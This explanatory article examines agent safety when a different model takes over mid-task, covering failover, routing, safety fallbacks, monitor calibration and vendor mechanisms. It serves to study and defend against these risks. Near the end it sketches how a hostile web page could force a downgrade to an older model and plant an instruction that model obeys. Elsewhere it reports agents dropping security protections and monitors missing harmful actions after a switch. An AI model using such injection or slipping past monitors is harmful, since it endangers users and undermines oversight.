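# Safety When an AI Agent Is Switched to a Different Model Mid-Task

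## How a running agent comes to be served by a different model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line. The model is one part of the program, and it can change while the task is running. Model substitution means any change of the model that serves an agent's requests, whatever the cause. This matters for safety because developers usually test an agent with one model, and their results may not hold for another.

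Suppose a coding agent is thirty steps into repairing a company's billing software. It has read a few dozen files, edited six of them and run the tests twice. Its requests go through a gateway, software that forwards requests to several model providers and retries them when they fail. At step thirty-one, the model's provider returns an error, so the gateway sends the same request to another company's model. That model receives the record of the first thirty steps and writes the thirty-first. The user sees a short pause and then more edits.

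Switching models during a run is ordinary engineering. Agno's *Fallback Models*, a documentation page for an agent-building framework, gives a short program in which OpenAI's GPT-4o calls a tool and loses its connection, and Anthropic's Claude finishes the run. Hermes Agent, a harness that works with many providers' models, switches automatically and, according to Nous Research's *Fallback Providers*, "continues from exactly where it left off, just using a different model". The switch is smooth by design. In *How to design a reliable fallback system for LLM apps*, the gateway vendor Portkey wants failures to "feel like a non-event" to users, but also wants operators to test the backup path as well as the main one.

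### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls and stops after one answer. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. To act, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as open a file or run a command. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The history is the messages, tool calls and results that a model reads when it continues a task.

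This design makes substitution easy because the model keeps no memory between steps. The harness has to supply the history at every step, and it can give the same text to a different model. The handoff is the moment when the receiving model continues from the history of the source model, the one that began the task. The receiving model may get less information than the source model had. Some Claude models keep their reasoning in blocks that certain other models cannot read, and according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the service drops those blocks when a model that cannot read them takes over.

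Many agents use more than one model. Sierra, which published *Preserving agent behavior while serving LLMs reliably*, uses separate models for classification, tool calling and writing replies, so replacing one model can change one function without affecting the others.

An agent may also have a monitor, a separate check that scores a model's inputs, outputs, actions or internal states and raises an alarm when the score reaches a set threshold. Some monitors are language models, and others are activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states. A monitor that is a language model can also be switched to a different model. For example, the check that classifies commands for approval in Hermes Agent has its own list of fallback models.

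### Causes of substitution

Failover means switching to another model because the first is unavailable, overloaded or too slow. The operator (whoever runs the agent) usually lists backup models in advance, and software tries them in order. Staff can also switch models by hand. GitLab's *AI Gateway*, a procedure for outages, lets engineers override the default models without the code change and full deployment that normally take 30 to 60 minutes.

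When an agent fails over, the backup is whichever model the operator listed, so it may be more or less capable or strict than the original. An example in OpenRouter's gateway guide, *Model Fallbacks*, lists MythoMax, a 13-billion-parameter model, as the backup for the latest Claude Sonnet. A backup from a second large provider may also be down. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that these overlapped, and Lyon (2026), in *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*, adds Gemini to the affected services. On such a day an agent may reach the third or fourth model on its list, probably the one its operator tested least.

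In routing, a program chooses a model for each request based on difficulty, cost or topic. The program is typically a small predictor that estimates how well each candidate model would answer, and some routers also consider queue lengths and recent delays. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry among the commercial systems that use routing. Routers tend to send requests that look easy to cheaper, weaker models and requests that look hard to stronger ones.

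The single-turn routers surveyed in the paper judge each query without regard to the state of the conversation. This is awkward for an agent because a request like "Delete the old copies" is simple to read, but its danger depends on what earlier steps established about which copies are old. Users also may not have a say in which models are in the pool. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes* for March 2026, enterprise customers can make GPT-5.4 mini the default for automatic routing while keeping it out of the menu where users pick a model.

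In a safety fallback, a different model takes over because a safety classifier flagged the request. The provider sets up the classifier and usually recommends the replacement, which may be less capable by design. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* gives the example of requests for exploit code, which can move from Claude Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's own apps, but developers who use the API must opt in. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a page the agent fetched can trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

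A refusal can also send a request to a less cautious model. OpenRouter includes moderation flags among the errors that can trigger a switch to the next model on the operator's list. That model need not be weaker or stricter, and the operator may have chosen it because it refuses less.

In covert replacement, a provider bills for one model and serves another without telling the customer. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists the likely substitutes as an older release, a smaller model from the same family or a model from another family, and the provider may use them for only a fraction of requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds quantized versions of the same model, which store its numbers at lower precision and so cost less to run. The aim is to save money, so the replacement is normally cheaper and often weaker. A provider could also serve the genuine model whenever a query resembles an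 audit. These descriptions do not show how common the practice is. Even among honest providers, a single model name covers several slightly different systems, because, as *API-TAIL* points out, they do not all serve a model in the same way.

Withdrawal and retirement both remove a model altogether, but retirement comes with warning. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes a deprecated stage in which a model still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. After retirement, requests to the model fail. The replacement is usually newer and more capable, and the operator has time to test it.

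A provider may withdraw a model without giving operators time to prepare. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic disabled its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, late on a Friday after the US Commerce Department invoked export controls. Operators who depended on either model had to fall back on an older one or another company's. Removing a model, with or without notice, can also cause an unplanned failover. Hermes Agent switches to its backup immediately when a provider returns "not found", so it will continue on the backup if a request for a missing model fails with that error.

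### Silent, logged and announced switches

A switch is announced if the person or program relying on the agent sees it, and silent if they don't, even if a log records it. Anthropic's apps announce a switch by showing a notice and labelling the answer with the model that wrote it. OpenRouter returns the name of the answering model in a field of each response, which helps only if someone reads the field. The post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2? (2026)* describes a silent switch that was logged. In February 2026, a programmer who had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that the tool had become slower and had a "very different feeling", turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 in the logs. In a covert replacement, the customer has no truthful log.

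A switch can be announced to the developer but not to the user. Anthropic's interface gives the name of the serving model to the developer's program, which may never pass it on to its user. A company can also announce a policy without announcing each use of it. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models. When the routing began, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". The Decoder reported that users got no notice at the time of the switch. Users have to suspect a switch before they ask about it, so these count as silent switches.

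A good result is weak evidence that nothing changed during the task. *The Detour Is the Danger (2026)* studied agents recovering from faults in the middle of a task, with no change of model. Some dropped a security protection along the way, and in 78% of those cases they still completed the task. A user who checked only the finished work would have missed this, and could also miss a loss of restraint after a model switch, although the study did not test that.

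### Switches between tasks and within one

When a model changes between tasks, the new model starts on fresh instructions, and the operator can test it first. If the change happens during a task, the new model inherits half-finished work and a history full of another model's decisions. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence (2026)* reports that leading models passed 81% of tasks they took over after a weaker model had already done something wrong, compared with 97% when they began the same tasks themselves.

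The distinction between switching models mid-task and switching between tasks is less clear when an agent keeps its history from one task to the next. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed the model only between sessions and kept the harness fixed. The receiving models still took on some of the source model's ways of reasoning and searching, both good and bad. The important factor is therefore how much of another model's history the receiving model reads, and starting a new session does not by itself clear that history.

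Products also differ in how long a switch lasts. After a safety fallback, Anthropic's apps stay on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Hermes Agent normally tries the original model again at the next user message, so a single outage can cause two handoffs. After the second, the original model continues from whatever the substitute model did.

### What a safety guarantee covers

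A safety guarantee for an agent is a tested claim about a whole configuration of model, harness, tools, monitor, monitor threshold and kind of input. It might read, "With model A, this harness, these nine tools and this monitor at a threshold of 0.8, the agent deleted files without permission in fewer than 1 in 200 test tasks of this type." If model B replaces model A, the claim may still be true, but the test no longer supports it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says that evaluating an agent means evaluating "the harness and the model working together".

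*Masked Erosion (2026)* measures how much the parts of an agent other than its model can matter. Its experiments put the same new model into harnesses that had lost different safeguards over rounds of self-improvement. The agent misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs when the harness kept a layer named AUTH and at least one other, in 9 of 40 with AUTH alone, and in 89 of 200 without AUTH. Calling the model "safe" or "unsafe" would therefore have missed most of what determined the harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise describes protection in layers, with model alignment, sandboxing (confining what a program can reach), blocking safeguards and monitoring. Switching models may leave the sandbox unchanged but change how the agent behaves inside it.

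Such claims are statistical estimates, not proofs, because agents behave differently from run to run. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row. This effect matters more for safety, where one failure can be enough to cause harm. An agent that stays within its limits in 99% of independent tasks has only a 37% chance of doing so in all of 100 tasks. Tests can also miss a problem. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test runs without a violation.

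A change of model is especially likely to affect three properties of an agent. The simplest is which requests the agent refuses.

Tool-use restraint means staying within the permitted tools, targets and actions, and not obeying instructions planted in data, such as an instruction on a web page to send out a password. Some of this restraint comes from the model and some from outside it. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to review each proposed tool call against the approved scope and to block the action if the review is unavailable ("fail closed"). Such a check survives a model switch better than the model's own caution, provided the check keeps working.

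A monitor is calibrated if its threshold still gives the alarm rates its operator chose. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of model A's harmless actions (its false-positive rate). Model B writes in a different style, and its harmless actions score slightly higher, so the same threshold now flags 6% of them, which is more than the reviewers can handle. If B's harmful actions score lower than A's did, the monitor also misses more of them, and no one gets a warning. Common accuracy metrics can fail to show both problems. For example, AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, does not depend on the threshold, so it can stay the same while the alarm rate changes a lot.

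### Two meanings of a "safer" replacement

Companies sometimes describe the receiving model as safer, meaning either that it should behave better or that it can do less with a dangerous request. OpenAI routes emotional conversations to a model that it designed to handle them "with extra care", which is safer in the first sense. Anthropic's safety fallback often relies on the second. A request that Anthropic blocks on Opus 5 may be acceptable on Opus 4.8, which is less capable and has safeguards of its own.

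The second sense works well for misuse, where the worry is how much expert help a person can extract, but much less well for an agent's own mistakes. A weaker model may write poorer exploits but be easier to fool with a planted instruction. It may also be worse at noticing that the folder it is about to delete holds the only copy of the billing records, and deleting a folder takes very little capability.

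## When a replacement part preserves a system's guarantee

Software engineers often replace parts of working programs, so they faced this problem long before language models existed. Their theory gives a condition under which a replacement keeps the old guarantees without new tests. When two models share an agent's work, elementary probability gives the rate at which the agent breaks a rule.

### Behavioural subtyping

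*A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) states the condition for objects, the bundles of data and operations that make up many programs. Anything a programmer can prove about objects of the original type must also hold for objects of the replacement type. A type that meets this requirement is called a behavioural subtype.

A replacement part can match the original's format without preserving the system's guarantee. A stack and a queue can both have one operation that adds an item and another that removes one, but the stack returns the newest item and the queue returns the oldest. A program written for a stack will accept a queue without any format error, then get items in the wrong order. Gateways rely on the same kind of match when they send an agent's request to a second model. Both models accept the same messages and return tool calls in the same format, but the format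 doesn't determine what those calls will do.

Three of Liskov and Wing's rules matter most for agents:

- **Pre-conditions** are what must be true before an operation can run. The replacement may demand no more than the original did.
- **Post-conditions** are what the operation guarantees afterwards. The replacement must deliver at least as much.
- **Constraints** relate earlier states to later ones. One of their examples is a set that can only grow, because it has an operation to insert items and none to delete them. A replacement with an added delete operation could handle every insertion correctly and still break this constraint.

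An agent's safety claims are often constraints, such as "every backup that existed when the task began still exists". A more capable replacement resembles the set with the extra operation. It may match the old model at everything the old model did, and also find a new way to delete backups.

The theory also covers switches that users aren't told about. Liskov and Wing describe two users who share a directory of "bags", collections that return their items in any order. One user stores a stack there, and the other keeps treating it as a bag. This works because a stack provides every guarantee that a bag does, so the other user doesn't need to know about the change. According to *A Calculus of Inheritance* (2026), Leavens and Naumann showed in 2015 that behavioural subtyping is necessary and sufficient for this kind of reasoning.

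### Why a language model cannot meet the condition

A proof of this kind needs a specification with a precise mathematical meaning. Liskov and Wing point out that if it is too weak, some true properties of the original cannot be proved from the specification, and the replacement need not preserve them. Most of a language model's good behaviour is unprovable in this way. Tests may show that model A rarely deletes files without asking, but nobody can derive that from a description of model A. Model B could therefore fit every written description of model A and still delete files without asking.

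Developers do publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), but the spec consists of principles in ordinary language. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how far such a document determines a model's behavior. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve models. On more than 70,000, most of the models diverged substantially.

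Five of the twelve were OpenAI models under the same spec. Language-model judges found a possible violation by at least one of the five on 23.9% of randomly sampled requests, and on 82.1% of requests where the five disagreed strongly. The judges agreed with each other only about 70% of the time. The requests were hard by design and the models are from 2025, so these percentages don't predict how often current models differ in ordinary work. The more lasting problem is that a replacement model could follow the spec perfectly and still behave differently from the original. Zhang and colleagues also found very different answers that all passed the compliance check.

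Even with a perfect specification, the safety of agents with general tools would be hard to verify. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it will run a dangerous program. The proof constructs an agent that runs some program p and, if p ever finishes, runs a dangerous program q. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether p finishes, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. Real agents have limited time and memory, which makes the question decidable but PSPACE-complete, so every known general method can take impractically long. These results rule out a universal checker but still leave room for a proof about one simple agent.

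The parts of an agent written in ordinary code can come much closer to meeting the condition. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) describes an enterprise system in which researchers swapped the model that composed the answers. The structure of the answers and their references to sources varied with the model and sometimes fell short. The protections enforced in code, such as those against leaking internal records, held with every model tested. However, code can enforce only rules that someone can state exactly, so it can enforce "do not write outside this folder" but not "do not delete anything the user would miss."

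For the model itself, a statistical promise is more realistic than a proof. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a contract with preconditions on the starting state. An agent satisfies the contract if, from any state that meets those preconditions, it has a probability of at least p of getting through the session without breaking a hard rule. By analogy with Liskov and Wing, B could replace A if it achieved at least the same p from every state in which it might have to take over.

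A handoff makes the pre-condition rule hard to satisfy. When B takes over at step thirty-one, it starts from the thirty-step history that A would have continued from. If B's developers tested it only on new tasks, their guarantee holds only when the history is empty. B's guarantee then requires more of its surroundings than A's did, which breaks the rule even if B scored well on those tests.

### Tests of the parts and tests of the whole

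In 1986 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker published axioms about what makes a set of tests adequate, meaning that it covers everything the tester's criterion requires. One of these, the anticomposition axiom, concerns a program P whose output becomes the input of a program Q. According to the axiom, as quoted in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software* (Rosenblum, 1997), a test set can be adequate for P, and P's outputs on those tests can be adequate for Q, even though the test set is not adequate for P followed by Q.

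Suppose programs P and Q each have ten possible paths. Ten tests can cover every path in both programs, but running P and then Q may produce a hundred combinations of paths, and ten tests cover at most ten of them. An agent that changes models has the same structure, since model A's work becomes model B's input.

Rosenblum accepts the axiom as "undeniably true" but finds it of limited use. It is only a claim that such programs exist, so it describes the worst case. It also treats adequacy as all or nothing, although testers rarely cover everything. Rosenblum instead judges a component's tests by the inputs that the surrounding system actually sends to it. He proves that a test set can be adequate for a component in general but inadequate for its use in a particular program. For a backup model, the relevant inputs are the histories that A leaves when it stops, and even ten thousand tests on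 new tasks might include none of these histories.

A combination can also be unsafe when each part is safe alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. Suppose model A reads configuration files, including the passwords in them, but never posts anything outside the company. Model B never opens files that contain passwords, but when it gets stuck, it posts its history to a public forum and asks for help. Neither model leaks passwords on its own, but if B takes over from A and gets stuck, it publishes the passwords in A's history. Like Weyuker's axiom, the proof shows that such pairs can exist, but not how common they are.

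### The violation rate of an agent that switches

Call a step risky if the agent could break a certain rule on it, for example by deleting files without permission. Let s be the share of risky steps that model B handles, a the rate at which A breaks the rule on the risky steps it keeps, and b the rate at which B breaks it on the steps it receives. The overall rate on risky steps is the weighted average of the two:

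r = (1 − s) × a + s × b

It is easy to put the wrong numbers into the formula. In this invented example, A breaks the rule on 0.1% of risky steps. B breaks it on 0.5% when it starts fresh and on 2% when it inherits A's history. B handles 5% of all steps but 60% of the risky ones, which is possible if risky steps are rare. In 1,000 steps, 50 might be risky, and B might handle 30 of those and 20 of the other 950.

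An operator who knows that B handles 5% of steps, and has tested B only on new tasks, would calculate a violation rate of 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 0.5% = 0.12%. But B handles 60% of the risky steps and commits violations in 2% of them, so the true rate is 0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 2% = 1.24%. In 10,000 risky steps, the operator would see 124 violations instead of the expected 12, and B would commit 120 of them.

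The operator has made two errors, treating switches as random and testing B only from a fresh start. The table shows the result of each combination.

| Share of risky steps that B handles | B's rate from a fresh start (0.5%) | B's rate with A's history (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as if switches were random | 0.12% | 0.195% |
| 60%, the true share | 0.34% | 1.24% |

Correcting only the share would multiply the estimate by 2.8, and correcting only B's rate would multiply it by 1.6. Correcting both multiplies it by 10, because the higher rate then applies to most of the risky steps.

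Safety fallbacks are the clearest case of non-random switching because they happen when a request looks dangerous. Routing can also switch models non-randomly when a risky request looks easy and so goes to a cheap model.

Another ten thousand trials of B on new tasks would not help, because they would give a more precise estimate of 0.5% when the number that matters is 2%. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a related result about statistical models of how an agent's components fail together. If the statistical model is wrong, more data narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value, and the mistake cannot be detected from the interval.

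### Exposure over a long task

Even a rare switch becomes likely if a task is long enough. If each call to the model has an independent chance f of causing a failover, the chance of at least one failover in n calls is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At 1% per call, a 10-call task has about a 10% chance, a 50-call task a 39% chance and a 200-call task an 87% chance.

The effect also depends on how long the switch lasts. If the agent returns to A after each failed call, B handles 1% of calls. If the agent stays with B for the rest of a 50-call task, B handles an average of 22% of the calls and has a 39% chance of handling the last one. So if an agent saves an irreversible action for the end, such as deploying code or sending a payment, B is more likely to handle that action than a typical step, even when outages are unrelated to risk.

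Real outages are not independent from call to call. If a provider's failures all occur within a few hours, fewer than 39% of tasks will encounter one, but those tasks may fail over repeatedly. Violations can cluster in the same way. Adding the violation rates for each step gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one violation, even if the steps are not independent. For 20 risky steps at 1.24% each, that limit is 24.8%. The limit is useless for long tasks because it exceeds 100% at 81 risky steps.

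### When a fallback makes an agent safer

The example assumes A is equally reliable on every risky step, but a safety classifier may pick out exactly those steps on which A would do badly. Let a* be the rate at which A would have broken the rule on the steps that B takes over. Compared with leaving A in charge, switching changes the overall rate by s × (b − a*), so it makes the agent safer whenever b is lower than a*, even if B is not the better model in general. If A would have broken the rule on 5% of the switched steps, the rate without switching would be 0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.04%, and the 1.24% rate with switching would be a large improvement.

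This defence works less well for failover, because when A is down, the alternative to B is to pause the task. A paused agent takes no forbidden actions, although it may leave a half-finished job in a harmful state. Switching to B is therefore justified only if the value of continuing the task outweighs B's 2% risk of a forbidden action.

In conventional software, failover usually means switching to an identical copy of the same program, and engineers are much warier of falling back on something different. Amazon almost never does this, according to *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), an article from its cloud business, AWS. AWS warns that a fallback can make the original problem worse, and that it may run so rarely that a bug stays hidden for years, until the engineers who wrote the fallback have forgotten how it works.

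A different model can also make an agent safer by checking its work. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 trials in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, they failed together on 90% of the trials in which either failed. Using a different model for one of them reduced this overlap significantly. The study did not involve switches during a task, but it suggests a danger for operators who use model B both to review model A's actions and as A's backup, because B reviews its own work after a failover. A worker and reviewer that each fail 2% of the time would fail together in 0.04% of cases if their failures were independent, but in about 1.9% if their failures overlapped as much as those of the same-model pair in the study.

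The theory does not give the actual rates. An operator can find s from logs if the logs record which model answered and someone marks the risky steps. Finding b requires experiments in which B continues from A's real histories, with enough trials to detect rare violations. The rate a* is the hardest to find because A never took the steps in question. Someone has to replay them with A, which is impossible once the provider has withdrawn the model.

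## How deployed products switch models

The way a product switches models determines how much of A's history reaches B and whether anyone can later tell which steps B handled. Companies document these designs, and Anthropic describes its safety fallback in enough detail to follow a single request through it.

### Anthropic's safety fallback

Suppose the billing agent runs on Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's API and opens a file of exploit code that someone left in the repository. A safety classifier flags the request as a cybersecurity risk, and Fable 5 does not answer it.

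The API returns the standard HTTP success code, but the response lists "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. It usually also includes a category, such as cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, or an attempt to extract the model's private reasoning. If the developer has not set up a fallback, nothing more happens until the harness reacts. Many harnesses may not detect the refusal, since Anthropic warns that monitoring based on error rates does not detect refusals.

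To let the agent continue, a developer adds a setting called "fallbacks" to the request. The API then runs the same request on another model and returns a single response. The developer can let Anthropic choose the replacement or list up to three models to try in order. Anthropic's choice depends on the category of the refusal and can change as its recommendations change, so a developer who wants to test the replacement should name it.

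The list can contain only models that Anthropic permits. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 5 or Opus 4.8, Opus 5 only to Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5.5 only to Sonnet 5. For Haiku 5.5, developers have to program the retry in their own software. No replacement model is recommended for requests refused as attempts to extract reasoning, so those refusals stand under the default setting.

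The response records the switch in three places. A "model" field names the model that wrote the returned message. A fallback marker, placed where one model's output ends and the next model's begins, names both models and the category of the refusal. A usage record lists every attempt, including the one the classifier stopped.

Only a classifier's refusal triggers this mechanism. If Fable 5 is overloaded, hits a rate limit or suffers a server error, the API returns the error, and the customer's code or gateway has to handle it. If the fallback model is overloaded or over its rate limit, the API does not try it and returns the original refusal. An agent that got past flagged files in testing may therefore stop at the same files when the fallback model is busy.

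The fallback setting also doesn't automatically apply to subagents, which some agents start from inside a tool to handle part of the job. Anthropic tells developers to give subagent calls their own fallback. Otherwise, the main agent could continue on Opus 4.8 while its subagent stops at the first refusal.

### What the receiving model reads

The fallback model gets the same instructions, tool list and earlier messages, including finished tool calls and their results. It does not get the source model's reasoning because, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, none of the permitted fallback models can read it.

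This could remove the explanation for a cautious decision. Fable 5 might have left a folder alone because it worked out that the payroll system uses it, even though the folder looks unused. If that conclusion appeared only in Fable 5's reasoning, Opus 4.8 would have no record of why the folder should be kept.

The loss of reasoning is temporary if the developer's code keeps the whole conversation. The API drops the reasoning only from the request to the fallback model, and if the task returns to Fable 5, that model can read both models' reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a conversation that switches to Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, keeps the reasoning of other Claude models, but one that switches from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1 loses Fable 5.2's reasoning.

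Some instructions can also be lost in a switch. Developers can insert system messages partway through a conversation, for example to tell the agent that the production database is now off limits. Not every Claude model accepts these messages, and Anthropic advises developers to omit them from requests to a model that doesn't. It also warns that any switch can lead to such a model. Unless the developer repeats the restriction in some other form, the new model will not receive it.

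A classifier can also stop a model that has already begun to answer. What the fallback model then receives depends on whether the developer chose streaming, in which the API sends the answer piece by piece as the model writes it:

- With streaming, the fallback model continues from the partial answer but receives only its text. Any reasoning or tool calls in that partial answer stay behind.
- Without streaming, the API discards the partial answer, and the fallback model writes a new one without seeing it.

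Streaming can also cause logging errors. The start of the response names the requested model before the switch happens, so a program that reads only the start will attribute the whole answer to the wrong model.

Anthropic tells developers that when the harness sends the conversation back on the next request, it should keep the text from before the marker but drop the reasoning and any calls to tools that the developer's own software runs. If the harness carries out each tool call as soon as it arrives, this can remove the record of actions already taken. For example, if a call deleted a file just before the classifier stepped in, the history that the next model reads would not show the deletion.

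Developers who write their own retry can cause the opposite problem by running an action twice. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and a retry can often continue from the partial answer without running them again. But the request's other settings sometimes prevent this, and then the only retry that works repeats the completed calls. Anthropic recommends reporting the cost or the error to the calling program instead of retrying silently. Repeating a search wastes a little money, but a call that changes something could do damage if it runs twice.

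### Sticky routing

For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends any request in the same conversation that includes the fallback setting straight to the model that took over. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. Without it, the customer would pay at every step for an attempt that the classifier would probably stop again, because the flagged material is still in the history.

One flagged file can therefore change the model for much of a task. If a classifier stops step 31 of a 100-step task and the remaining work takes 40 minutes, Opus 4.8 may handle steps 31 through 100. Only step 31 carries a fallback marker, because no model declined the later requests. An operator who counts markers will record one switched step instead of 70, but the model field and the usage record identify the model at every step.

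Sticky routing is also not guaranteed. Anthropic tells developers to be ready for the API to retry the original model at any time. In a task lasting several hours, Fable 5 might return after the first hour, read what Opus 4.8 did, reach the same flagged file, and trigger another switch to Opus 4.8.

### Automatic switching in Anthropic's apps

Anthropic's apps, including its coding agent Claude Code, switch models automatically when a request is flagged. If the user turns this off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a less capable model. Pausing is safer when someone is watching the agent, but if nobody is, it can leave a job half-finished overnight.

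The replacement model depends on the topic and the original model. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

| Model the user chose | Risky cybersecurity request | Risky biology request | Work on building frontier language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
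| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

An agent running on Fable 5 that does both security and laboratory work could be switched to either of two Opus models, so an operator who tests only one of them has not covered every fallback.

Two users may also get different results from the same request. Anthropic is refining its safeguards partly by considering "trust signals" about each account, so tests on a company's long-standing account may not predict what happens on a customer's new one.

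An attacker may be able to choose which model runs, because a page that the agent reads can trigger a switch. Someone who controls a web page could fill it with exploit code to make any agent that reads it drop to an older model, and add a planted instruction that the older model is more likely to follow. Anthropic's description of the design implies that a page could force the switch in this way. The planted instruction would work only if the older model were easier to fool. Switching back by hand may not help, because the flagged text stays in the conversation and can trigger another fallback.

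### Failover in gateways and agent frameworks

Anthropic's API returns overload and server errors to the customer, so what happens to an agent during an outage depends on other software. Products differ in what triggers a switch to another model, what they pass to that model and how they show the change.

In Agno's example, Claude takes over after a tool call, but the example does not show whether Claude receives the result of that call or only the original request. If Claude gets only the request, it may call the tool a second time. The example's code also prints the answer without checking which model wrote it.

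OpenRouter names the answering model in each response. It also tells developers who use Fable 5.1 to pass reasoning blocks back unchanged and to expect log entries about mismatched blocks after a model switch. A developer can learn from these entries that the agent lost some of its reasoning in the switch, but they are routine and easy to ignore.

During an outage, a gateway may also send a few steps to another company's model and then switch back to Claude. Anthropic accepts the other model's work as text and tool calls, and Claude's earlier reasoning remains usable. When Claude resumes, it has its own reasoning from before the outage, followed by several actions that it did not choose and may not know the reasons for.

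Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, is more reluctant to change models. Its software can switch providers and keep the same model, because several companies may offer it (GPT models, for example, are available from both OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure). The software limits how many requests it sends each provider, lowers the limit sharply when the provider starts rejecting requests, and raises it gradually as requests succeed. Without these limits, traffic could rush from one provider to another, overload it, and rush back. When capacity runs short, the software drops low-priority requests first.

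Changing providers can cause an agent to lose information even when the model stays the same. Several recent Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, produce reasoning that can be used only in the account that created it or a linked one. If a gateway moves a task from Anthropic's API to an unlinked Amazon account, the model may continue without its earlier reasoning, and a log that records only the model's name will not show the change.

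If the preferred model remains unavailable, Sierra's router can choose the next model from a list that the company has already checked for that job. It does not switch if the job needs a feature that only one model has, or if the user has already begun to see a reply. Sierra gives tone and consistency as the reasons for the second rule. The rule prevents a switch partway through a visible reply but still allows one between two tool calls, where a model with different judgment could do more harm.

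Sierra acknowledges that a silent switch can change an agent's decisions. It also promises that unstable infrastructure will never make an agent behave inconsistently, but it publishes no measurements of behaviour before and after a switch. The list of checked models is a sensible precaution, but how much protection it gives depends on whether Sierra tested those models on half-finished conversations, which Sierra does not say.

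### OpenAI's cybersecurity rerouting

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its framework for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether the content is harmful or could seriously help an attacker. OpenAI uses the results to route some high-risk traffic to less capable models, among other things.

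OpenAI tuned the monitor to miss as few risky responses as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result. On a deliberately difficult set of borderline cases and earlier failures, the reasoning model caught 88.8% of the risky responses, but only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were risky. The share of false alarms could be much lower in ordinary use, but each false alarm can still switch legitimate work to a weaker model.

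The system card also shows which protections would remain after such a switch. Codex, the product in which the model runs, confines the agent to a sandbox that doesn't depend on the model. By default, the sandbox blocks network access and restricts edits to the user's project. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.3-Codex not to undo a user's changes, by having a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarding the model for leaving them alone. OpenAI lists this training among the protections specific to that model, so an operator cannot assume that the replacement will also preserve a user's changes.

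At first, the program on the user's computer had no dedicated warning for these switches. Matin (2026), in *add(core): safety check downgrade warning*, added one to Codex's code on 16 February, eleven days after OpenAI published the system card. The program compares the model the server reports with the model the user requested. If they differ, it warns the user that the request went to GPT-5.2. It can detect a change even in the middle of a response.

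Another change the next day let other programs built on Codex receive their own notification. *Feat: add model reroute notification* gives it fields for both models, the conversation, the turn and the reason for the switch. The only reason listed is high-risk cyber activity. *codex-protocol* (2026) describes the notification as general enough for later uses, "including capacity planning", so it could also report switches unrelated to safety.

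Repeated flags could also send all of an account's requests, even harmless ones, to the weaker model, GPT-5.2, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's guide based on OpenAI's documentation. This lasted until the user gained approval through OpenAI's access programme for security work or the restriction ended. Users soon disputed how accurate and visible the rerouting was.

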